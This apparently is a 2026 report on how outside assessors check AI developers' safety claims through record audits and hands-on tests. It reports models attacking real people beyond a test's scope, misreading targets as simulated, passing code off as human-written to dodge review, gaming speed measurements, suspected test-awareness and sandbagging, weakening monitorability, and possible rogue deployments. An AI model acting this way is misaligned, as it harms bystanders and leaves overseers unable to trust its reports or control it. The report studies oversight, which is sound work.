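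OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card has two sections on AISI's work, one on alignment and one on how easily others can monitor the model. Forkast describes AISI's findings as further evidence of active concealment by the model. These findings add to OpenAI's High ratings but neither confirm nor correct them, because the ratings are about what the model is able to do.

SecureBio also tested Sol before release, using a mix of harmless and dangerous biology questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a refusal rate of 66% on the high-risk questions, whereas the best models reach over 90% by combining their own refusals with filters around the model. The meaning of the 66% therefore depends on which filters were active. The result does not by itself refute OpenAI's conclusion that its safeguards were sufficient for the launch, but it is a reason to ask for more evidence.

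### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking in its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. This was a cautious judgment based on preliminary tests. In Irregular's own tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded every time at two of the three groups of short challenges but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

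AISI then tested the model on Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Zero Energy, unlike AISI's earlier simulations, has no planted route for an attacker to find, and that its design went through a security review. A model can get in only by finding a weakness that the builders didn't know about.

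AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated technical fault cut off GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its simulated networks before. AISI's experts could only learn this by looking at how the models worked, because a pass rate does not distinguish original research from known tricks.

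On November 17, OpenAI reported in its system card that both of its GPT-6.2 models met the Critical threshold. AISI published its results two weeks later and said that they supported the rating. This confirmation is unusually direct because the test closely matches one half of OpenAI's definition, which describes a novel attack on a hardened target, carried out from start to finish with only a high-level goal. All 23 finished runs succeeded, so the result is very unlikely to be luck.

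The match isn't perfect. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, similar to that of an attacker who already has a foothold, although the models had no login details. Nobody was defending the network during the test. The network was also smaller than most company networks, so it had fewer ways in but less to search. Experts still had to decide whether a network like that counts as a hardened target.

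### Short tests and changing versions

SecureBio had access to checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for eight days, while a developer's staff may spend months with a model. In a short test, outsiders can easily miss a weakness that appears only in long projects, or an ability that users take weeks to discover. Longer access, such as the employee-like access that Anthropic has begun to give METR, should help. Outsiders also have an advantage over a developer's staff: bodies such as AISI run the same tasks on models from several companies, while few employees of one developer have used a rival's unreleased models.

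The tested version may also differ from the one the public gets. SecureBio's checkpoints of GPT-5.5 differed slightly from the released model, so it planned to repeat its tests. The differences can be large enough that an early report leads readers to underestimate the model. After its first report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint that completed the 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also completed the industrial control simulation, which no earlier model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts.

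A tested model can also have weaker safeguards than the released one. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, and OpenAI later launched the model with tighter limits on higher-risk hacking help. The Zero Energy results are therefore good evidence of the model's capabilities but poor evidence of what a member of the public could get it to do. Assessors need the exact release configuration to test that, and AISI didn't have it when it tried to verify the GPT-5.5 fix.

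The obvious remedy is to repeat a few key tests on the released model and publish any differences, as SecureBio planned to do. Repeating the tests can show whether the basis for the release decision still holds, though the results come too late to inform that decision.

### Weak elicitation and failure to find

A model may score low because assessors tested it badly. In AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, performance was still rising when the model reached its token limits, so higher limits would have produced better results. AISI has since reported that raising such limits changes the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the best models appear to be improving.

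The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy. AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" even for the two models that succeeded.

Failing to find an ability is especially weak evidence that a model lacks it when the assessors made only a few attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and a real attacker can keep trying. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not break into fully hardened targets. That may have been true of Irregular's targets, since they differed from AISI's, but Zero Energy would have surprised anyone who took the finding to mean that the model couldn't attack hardened networks.

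Assessors can answer part of this objection with a larger computing budget. It need not be enormous, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost about $168. They can also report how hard they tried. If the score was still climbing when the budget ran out, they haven't found the model's limit and shouldn't claim to have. But more computing power won't help assessors who never think of the right prompt or tool. OpenAI concedes something similar in the GPT-5.5 card, where it describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model might do.

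### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, which METR suspected in Opus 4.6, matters most for tests of what a model is inclined to do rather than what it can do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

That does not mean the model changed its behavior in 96% of cases, because it could have suspected a test and acted as it would have anyway. Anthropic came closer to measuring the effect, using tools that examine the model's internal states. An automated judge found signs that awareness of a test had influenced one of the model's choices in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic offered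 little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without one, outsiders can't tell how far to discount the model's good behavior.

Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5.5 show that a reassuring result is less reliable when the model suspects it is being tested. Apollo gave the model an incentive to score below 50% on a test, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. It scored 99.6%. But in 52% of these samples, the model's writing showed at least moderate awareness that this might be an alignment test, and it sometimes named the kind of test correctly. It showed no such awareness when Apollo removed the incentive. The model may have scored well because it is honest about its abilities, or because it suspected a test.

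Awareness of being tested matters less when a model demonstrates an ability. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has the skill to do so, whatever it believes about the network. But a model might hide a skill, which would make a low score even harder to interpret.

Bad behavior is still informative when it happens in a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend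 that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The incident also showed that testing a capable model, unlike auditing records, can harm outsiders if the test environment is not properly sealed. AISI simulated everything when it tested GPT-6 Astra for the same kind of behavior before the model's release. The model carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did so less often.

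Improvements are harder to interpret. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested in this way. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be better training or the models detecting that they were being tested. More tests of the same kind are unlikely to settle this, since the models would behave well in either case.

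### How assessors can respond to evaluation awareness

More realistic tests might help, but realism is hard to achieve. In another AISI experiment, an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw worked out the institute's name from inside a sandbox, an isolated test environment, despite initial countermeasures. It also inferred the identity of one of the human operators.

OpenAI has a promising way to make tests more realistic. For GPT-5.5, it took the opening parts of real coding sessions inside the company and had the new model continue them, with a simulator replacing tools that could affect the outside world. When another model was asked which of two sessions was real, it was right only 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Outside assessors could use the same method if developers gave them suitable records of real use.

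Reasoning traces also help, because a model may write down that it suspects it is being tested. Assessors can then compare how it behaves when it mentions a test and when it doesn't. But models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The maximum for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A trace that doesn't mention a test is therefore now weaker evidence that the model didn't suspect one.

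Following a model after its release avoids much of the problem, because people then use it for real work, which looks less like a test. METR relied partly on this kind of evidence when it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Before a release, assessors could write down what they expect to see in the following months, then check those predictions against incidents and user reports. Over several releases, this would build a record of how good their judgment is.

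## What happened when one judgment was checked against both kinds of evidence?

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. METR checked that judgment over the next three months, using both the company's record and its own test results. METR agreed with the conclusion but decided that Anthropic's reasoning did not support it.

### What Anthropic had to go on

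Anthropic's report argued that Opus 4.6 was neither able nor very close to being able to do all the work that AI research needs. Anthropic understands AI research better than other fields, so it used it as an early proxy for others, such as energy or weapons development. It therefore rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

The company's automated tests no longer gave much support to the first step. On one internal suite, Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. Another suite used scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The suite's designer had set that cutoff by judgment. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady, but had "low confidence" in this.

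That left the survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months if its tools and scaffolding (the software that manages a model's work) improved. Anthropic deliberately included infrastructure staff and people from general research channels. Some of their experience was with earlier versions of the model.

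Besides the count of none out of 16, Anthropic reported where staff thought the model fell short. They said it could not manage an ambiguous, week-long task by itself, did not know enough about the organization to set priorities, and had "raw power" but lacked taste. An outsider could test some of these comments, for instance by giving the model an ambiguous, week-long task. But Anthropic's headline result was the count of opinions, which is much harder to test.

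In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi responded "Yikes" to Anthropic's decision to go ahead based on a staff survey, but agreed that Anthropic could release the model under the safeguards it had chosen. So a reader of the public documents could already accept the decision while rejecting the method behind it.

### What METR found in the survey

METR began its official review on March 6, when Anthropic sent it a private supplement with the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring the pace of research. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. On April 27 it sent two finished versions of the review, one on the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published both on May 8.

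The survey questions had a problem that was not visible in the published summary. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the lowest available answer to the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

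The survey's wording may also have influenced staff's answers. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and Anthropic told staff at the top of the survey that it was a main input on "ruling out or in" ASL-4, the level of safety measures above the one that applied to Opus 4.6. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing might lead staff to understate what the model could do, but it rated the issue minor and did not object to telling them what the survey was for.

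Anthropic had followed up only with the five people who at first gave higher answers. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. This time METR saw summaries of the exchanges and found no reason to suspect strong pressure, so it rated this issue minor too.

A one-sided follow-up can distort a survey even if nobody feels pressure. If some of the five imagined too easy a threshold, some of the other eleven may have imagined one that was too hard. Anthropic didn't follow up with those eleven, so clarification could only lower the number of high answers.

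One of the five never directly said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic's report counted this missing answer as a "no", though the company told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed the more accurate summary that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer the question. In its original review, METR rated the miscount a significant issue. Anthropic disclosed the missing answer in private correspondence, so readers of the published documents could not have found it.

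### Why METR distrusts self-reports

METR would still have had some doubts if the questions had been better, because it doesn't think people are good at judging how AI affects their work. It bases this on the randomized trials it has run, including one published in July 2025. In that trial, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks and were allowed to use AI tools on a randomly chosen subset. They believed the tools had made them faster, but they had taken longer with them.

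Those tools are now far out of date, so the trial is poor evidence about how much AI helps programmers today. But it is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about work they have just finished. Anthropic's question was harder, because staff had to forecast what a model could do after months of improvements to the software around it. METR was especially skeptical of such forecasts from people who had spent little time with the model.

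The trial does not show which way Anthropic's staff were wrong, if they were. The developers in the trial overrated the AI. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their "no" was more likely to be right than it looked. Anthropic has reported a similar pattern with its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it focused on positive claims and so was less likely to find cases where staff had underrated the model.

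The wording of the February survey pushed answers in the other direction, towards underrating the model. Nobody knows which effect was larger, but METR doesn't need to know, because a noisy answer can't justify a rating of "very low" even if it happens to be correct.

METR still uses surveys. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI tools at work, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. That is more than twenty times as many people as Anthropic asked. A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but not an error that most respondents share. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists observational evidence and economic modelling alongside a survey in its work on how far AI is automating research and software engineering. Observational evidence and modelling can catch errors that survey respondents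 share.

### Two gaps that a better survey would not fill

METR also objected to the structure of the argument, because even if Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, it might still speed it up dramatically. METR gave the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyzes the results while humans choose the overall direction.

This gap was visible in the risk report itself. Anthropic ended the section by quoting its own recommendations for the industry, which cover models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. It then said that its models did not fit this description, although the section had argued only that they couldn't fully automate the work.

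The survey gave Anthropic a reason to discuss acceleration, because staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. Doubling each person's output does not necessarily double the pace of research, but the section did not explain why the two might differ.

METR's other structural objection was that Anthropic had not explicitly justified its proxy. Anthropic assumed that AI research would show signs of dangerous automation before fields such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it, preferably with evidence comparing the fields. METR did not investigate the claim in depth, because it lacked expertise in those fields.

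### A sound conclusion from unsound reasoning

METR graded the main claims separately in its updated review:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields and isn't very close | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
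| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The risk would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not graded | Yes |

METR accepted Anthropic's claims about the model and its conclusion about the risk, but was not sure that the claims supported the conclusion.

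If METR had seen only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough. Anthropic privately sent some further evidence, including an analysis of how its staff used the model, results on the trend in its models' abilities, and examples of mistakes by Opus 4.6. METR found that this evidence made a low risk more plausible but still did not support a "very low" rating.

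Evidence from outside Anthropic supplied what was missing. METR had its own test results for Opus 4.6. The public had also been using the model for months, and there were no credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of science.

The test results included estimates of the length of software tasks the model could complete, and early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR developed with Epoch AI. In MirrorCode, a model has to recreate a complex program without seeing the source code. METR reports that current AI agents can complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks, but this result needs some interpretation before it can be treated as evidence that they can replace researchers.

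METR's wider work in early 2026 suggests why it may not be. Across several companies' models, METR found that agents did well when progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding a program, and significantly worse when a task needed strategic judgment. Anthropic's staff had made a similar complaint, that Opus 4.6 lacked taste. This agreement is more informative than the count of 16 answers because METR reached its finding largely by other means.

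### How far the case reaches

METR did not fully reassess Anthropic's judgment with hands-on testing. Its task-length estimates were not collected for this review, and they measure performance on software tasks. The survey asked whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's whole job after three months of improvements to the tools. A model might complete long programming tasks and still be a poor substitute for a junior colleague, or it might fail them now and succeed with better tools. METR's experts therefore had to use their own judgment to draw an answer from the test results.

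METR had read Anthropic's conclusion and reasons before making its own assessment, so the assessment was not blind either. In its separate review of the sabotage report, METR had already agreed with a "very low" rating for the same model. Anthropic's opinion is unlikely to have affected the test scores, but it could have affected how METR weighed them.

As in the sabotage review, the evidence from public use is limited mainly to things people would notice. A large speed-up inside one AI company might never become public, which was the possibility Anthropic's argument had left open.

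Anthropic also had none of that evidence at the time of release, so METR's statement that it would probably have disagreed is more relevant to judging the February decision. METR could in principle have run its tests before the release, on a pre-release version.

The staff's forecast could be checked by the time METR published its review, because its three-month window had closed or nearly closed. Anthropic could have asked the same 16 people whether anyone had managed to turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for a junior researcher. In Anthropic's next survey, only 1 of 18 participants thought that Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model, was already a drop-in replacement. This indirectly suggests that the "no" about Opus 4.6 was right, though it is still staff opinion.

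### What Anthropic changed

METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the February report. The first would make clear that one person had never directly answered the question. The second would describe the scaffolding improvements as "modest", because the survey had asked staff to assume only modest ones. Because it expected these corrections, METR dropped one significant and one minor issue from its updated review. The corrections make the description of the survey more accurate but don't make the survey any stronger, and METR's objections about the 50% option, the staff's calibration and the structure of the argument remained.

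The larger changes came with the Mythos Preview system card in April. Anthropic surveyed 18 people, which hardly meets METR's request for a larger sample. One participant thought the model was already a replacement, and four thought it had a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic published these answers without first following up with the participants. It suspected that a "clarifying dialogue" would have lowered the numbers, as it had before, but readers could see the staff's original answers.

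The survey also mattered less than the company's daily use of the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, judged that use qualitatively after talking to employees and observing their work. This judgment is in one respect harder to audit than the survey, because METR could count the survey's 16 answers again, which isn't possible with an executive's impressions.

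To make up for this, Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, a user asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After it finished optimizing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a faster measurement by chance. Such examples give outsiders something specific to discuss, but Anthropic chose them to illustrate the model's limits, and they don't show how often it fails.

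The card also covered acceleration, which the February argument had left out. Under Anthropic's policy, doubling the pace of AI progress now crossed the threshold, even without full automation. The company combined many benchmarks into one index and found that its models had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the data. It interviewed the people responsible and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

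Anthropic also explained why having productive staff does not necessarily mean rapid progress. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power to try out ideas at scale, so the company estimated that staff would need roughly ten times that uplift to double the overall pace. This step was missing in February. It still relies on Anthropic's judgment of how much progress speeds up with extra research effort, but a critic can dispute that estimate with numbers.

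METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, so this time Anthropic had some outside evidence when it made its decision. METR's criticism may have prompted some of these changes, since Anthropic had received METR's list of disagreements in March. Anthropic also had its own reasons, including a much stronger model and a newly worded threshold.

In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 again placed the model well below the company's human engineers. The supporting material included internal measures of how much AI was speeding up research, close to what METR had recommended, and new examples of failures, such as the model trying to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic described METR's testing as "consistent with this conclusion", but this is weak support because METR's tests had found no upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. Anthropic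 made a similar statement about Mythos 5.1, although METR had based much of its assessment of that model on the company's own material.

By August, Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, that was not saturated. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, says the test asks a model to find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model scoring 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%.

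Outsiders can track CoBench scores, but the scores need careful interpretation. Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained. This is especially odd because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, which should have put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage. The 85% bar is also an expert judgment, like the earlier 0.6 cutoff. After Opus 4.6 passed that cutoff, Anthropic turned to its staff for a different answer, so the new bar will be useful only if the company accepts the result when a model reaches it.

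The August report also covered fields beyond AI, which is relevant to METR's objection about the proxy. According to thezvi, Anthropic considered robotics, biotechnology, energy, semiconductors and several other fields, and mostly found that it was too early for AI to have had much effect. It estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by about 10%, based on an interview with one person.

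## How much access does each check need, and who can refuse it?

METR found the miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey only because Anthropic had sent it a private supplement that the company could have withheld. Most of the access that outside assessors have had to AI developers depended on this kind of consent. The two checks require assessors to ask for different things.

| Check | What the assessor needs | What can go wrong without it | Why a developer might refuse |
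|---|---|---|---|
| Record audit | The unredacted argument and the documents behind it | The public version may leave out the company's doubts | Rivals could learn trade secrets |
| Record audit | Private interviews with staff | The auditor hears only the official account | Staff may reveal secrets or legal problems |
| Record audit | Raw data, such as survey answers and test logs | A summary may miscount or overstate the results | The data may identify staff or customers |
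| Hands-on reassessment | A version of the model close to the released one | The results may not apply to the model people use | Details may leak before the launch |
| Hands-on reassessment | A version without safeguards | Refusals may hide what the model can do | A thief could use it to cause harm |
| Hands-on reassessment | The model's reasoning traces | Assessors may mistake cheating or refusal for something else | Rivals could train their own models on the traces |
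| Hands-on reassessment | Weeks of testing and a large computing budget | A low score may only reflect a short test | Testing may delay the release |

A developer can also weaken a check without refusing anything. For example, AISI couldn't verify OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.5's safeguards because the version it received had a configuration fault.

### Trade secrets and security

The main objection to a record audit is that the evidence is commercially valuable. A company's argument about automated AI research shows how fast its models are improving and why, which its rivals would like to know.

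Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reply that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their systems. They suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or that an AI system could summarize or analyze material the company cannot share directly.

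Reading the originals on site is a much better option for checking a tacit judgment. The revealing evidence is often a small detail, such as the "<50%" in Anthropic's survey, which a summary could easily leave out. An auditor who has read everything can also tell the public whether the redactions matter. METR read the unredacted sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and its review covers the redactions Anthropic made for the public version.

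When outsiders test a model, the main worries are theft and misuse. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, set up a task force on the problem and held three workshops in late 2025. The resulting report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), lists seven security risks. Somebody could use an evaluator's access to steal the model, learn enough to reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it or find a way around its safeguards. An evaluator could also expose material by accident, have their login stolen, or still have access after the work ends.

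The report gives a rough severity rating to each of these risks under each of six types of access, which range from querying the model to seeing its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. It also proposes technical, procedural and contractual protections and specifies whether the developer, the evaluator or both should provide them. Its general principle is that evaluators should get only the access they need, for only as long as they need it.

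This lets both sides negotiate something more specific than whether to grant access at all. AISI had to run GPT-5.5 to find out whether it could attack a network, but it didn't need to take a copy away. A developer worried about theft can therefore allow a lot of useful testing on its own computers. Google supported the project, and people from AI companies took part in the workshops, so the ratings partly reflect developers' concerns. The matrix is also designed for testing models, so it is less help to an auditor who wants to see meeting minutes or talk to staff.

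Some tests need a version of the model that the developer would never release, and these tests can go wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had disabled Claude Mythos 5's cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access for the test in which it attacked real people. The model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests. The incident is a good reason for strict conditions on this kind of access, but refusing it altogether would prevent assessors from learning what the model can do when its safeguards fail.

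### Assurance levels

Readers of an assessment also need to know how much access the assessors had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. They use "audit" to cover both examining records and testing systems.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, they could rule out any material deception by the company.

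The paper places the best current practice at level 1 and recommends that level for all developers of the most advanced models. It recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which would have to share more private information and let auditors rely less on company statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. So even a good audit today can't rule out the kind of lying that METR's reviews also couldn't rule out.

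Some of the authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which would both benefit if developers had to give outsiders more access. The levels are still useful, because they would stop a company from describing a light review and a deep one with the same word. They would be more useful if, as the paper also proposes, each finding listed the assumptions it depends on and lapsed when one of them no longer held. METR's agreement about Opus 4.6, for example, would lapse if there were credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of science.

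### METR's pilot at four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report combines both checks in more depth than any other assessment so far. The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. According to METR, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces. They also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

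METR could therefore compare what a company said about a model with how the model performed, even for models the public could not use. It wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies decided which of their private facts it could disclose. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

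The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. Earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. When a company can veto a report, readers can't tell whether a favorable one is typical of what the assessor found or just the one the company allowed to be published.

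The companies could also limit what the public learned by redacting or anonymizing private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. It says the companies redacted nothing else that was important to those conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is much better than having to trust the companies.

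Each company could also leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information, which seems the more serious weakness. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst results had left, the public would have seen a report on four companies and had no way of knowing about the fifth. There is no sign that this happened. A future agreement could let companies leave but require METR to announce that they had.

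METR offered companies a silent exit because it depends on good relations with them, and it also avoided inviting comparisons between them. The pilot's terms have not become standard, since OpenAI kept the right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR tentatively plans to repeat the pilot in late 2026 and thinks future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

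### How the US government controls access

Governments have better security than nonprofits and more influence over developers. The US government has used its position to get access for itself and, for a time, to delay others' access.

Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told officials to design a voluntary framework for testing new models. Under it, developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based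 on a classified test of their hacking abilities.

Thirty days is fairly generous, given that SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 and METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. But the order provides access only to models, not to the developer's records. The classified test covers only hacking, so it wouldn't help anyone check a judgment about biological weapons or automated AI research.

The government's own decisions also lack outside review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with "no outside validation". It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's, assess the standards. These centers don't take money from the developers, and many already have secure facilities and suitable staff. This would add a step,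 but an outside reviewer could notice a mistake.

The White House finalized the framework in early August. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported at the time that it refused to disclose the contents or who had seen them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it still had not released the document in September. The document remained unreleased in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what was still unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported that the review applies only to closed models, which their developers tightly control.

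It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. The order states it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes Anthropic as saying it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Officials had earlier failed to get the company to hold the models back.

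Later that month the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time it had asked an American company in advance to restrict a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and the government cleared a broad launch in July.

Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that these steps amount to licensing and that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a strong critic of the administration, though Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He is probably right that a developer would now find it hard to refuse the government access. That makes hands-on government testing more likely, but it doesn't give the public any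 of the results.

### Why AISI lost access for a time

In September, Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had not taken part in pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had announced that only a set of US organizations had access to the model and that it was working with the government to widen access.

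The reason became clearer later that month, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official told Politico that the request was "because they're American companies". According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners.

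This argument has some merit when a model is very good at hacking, because defenders benefit from a head start. But the delay can make AISI lose its chance to influence a release. The two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, two days before the story broke, and Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test them. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 involved too little testing to replace the work AISI would have done.

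On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, via Reuters, 2026). AISI has since published results from pre-release versions of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2, so it evidently has access again. Its position is still weak because it is a British body that tests mostly American models, and a decision in Washington can end its access even if the developer is willing to cooperate.

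### Is CAISSI independent enough?

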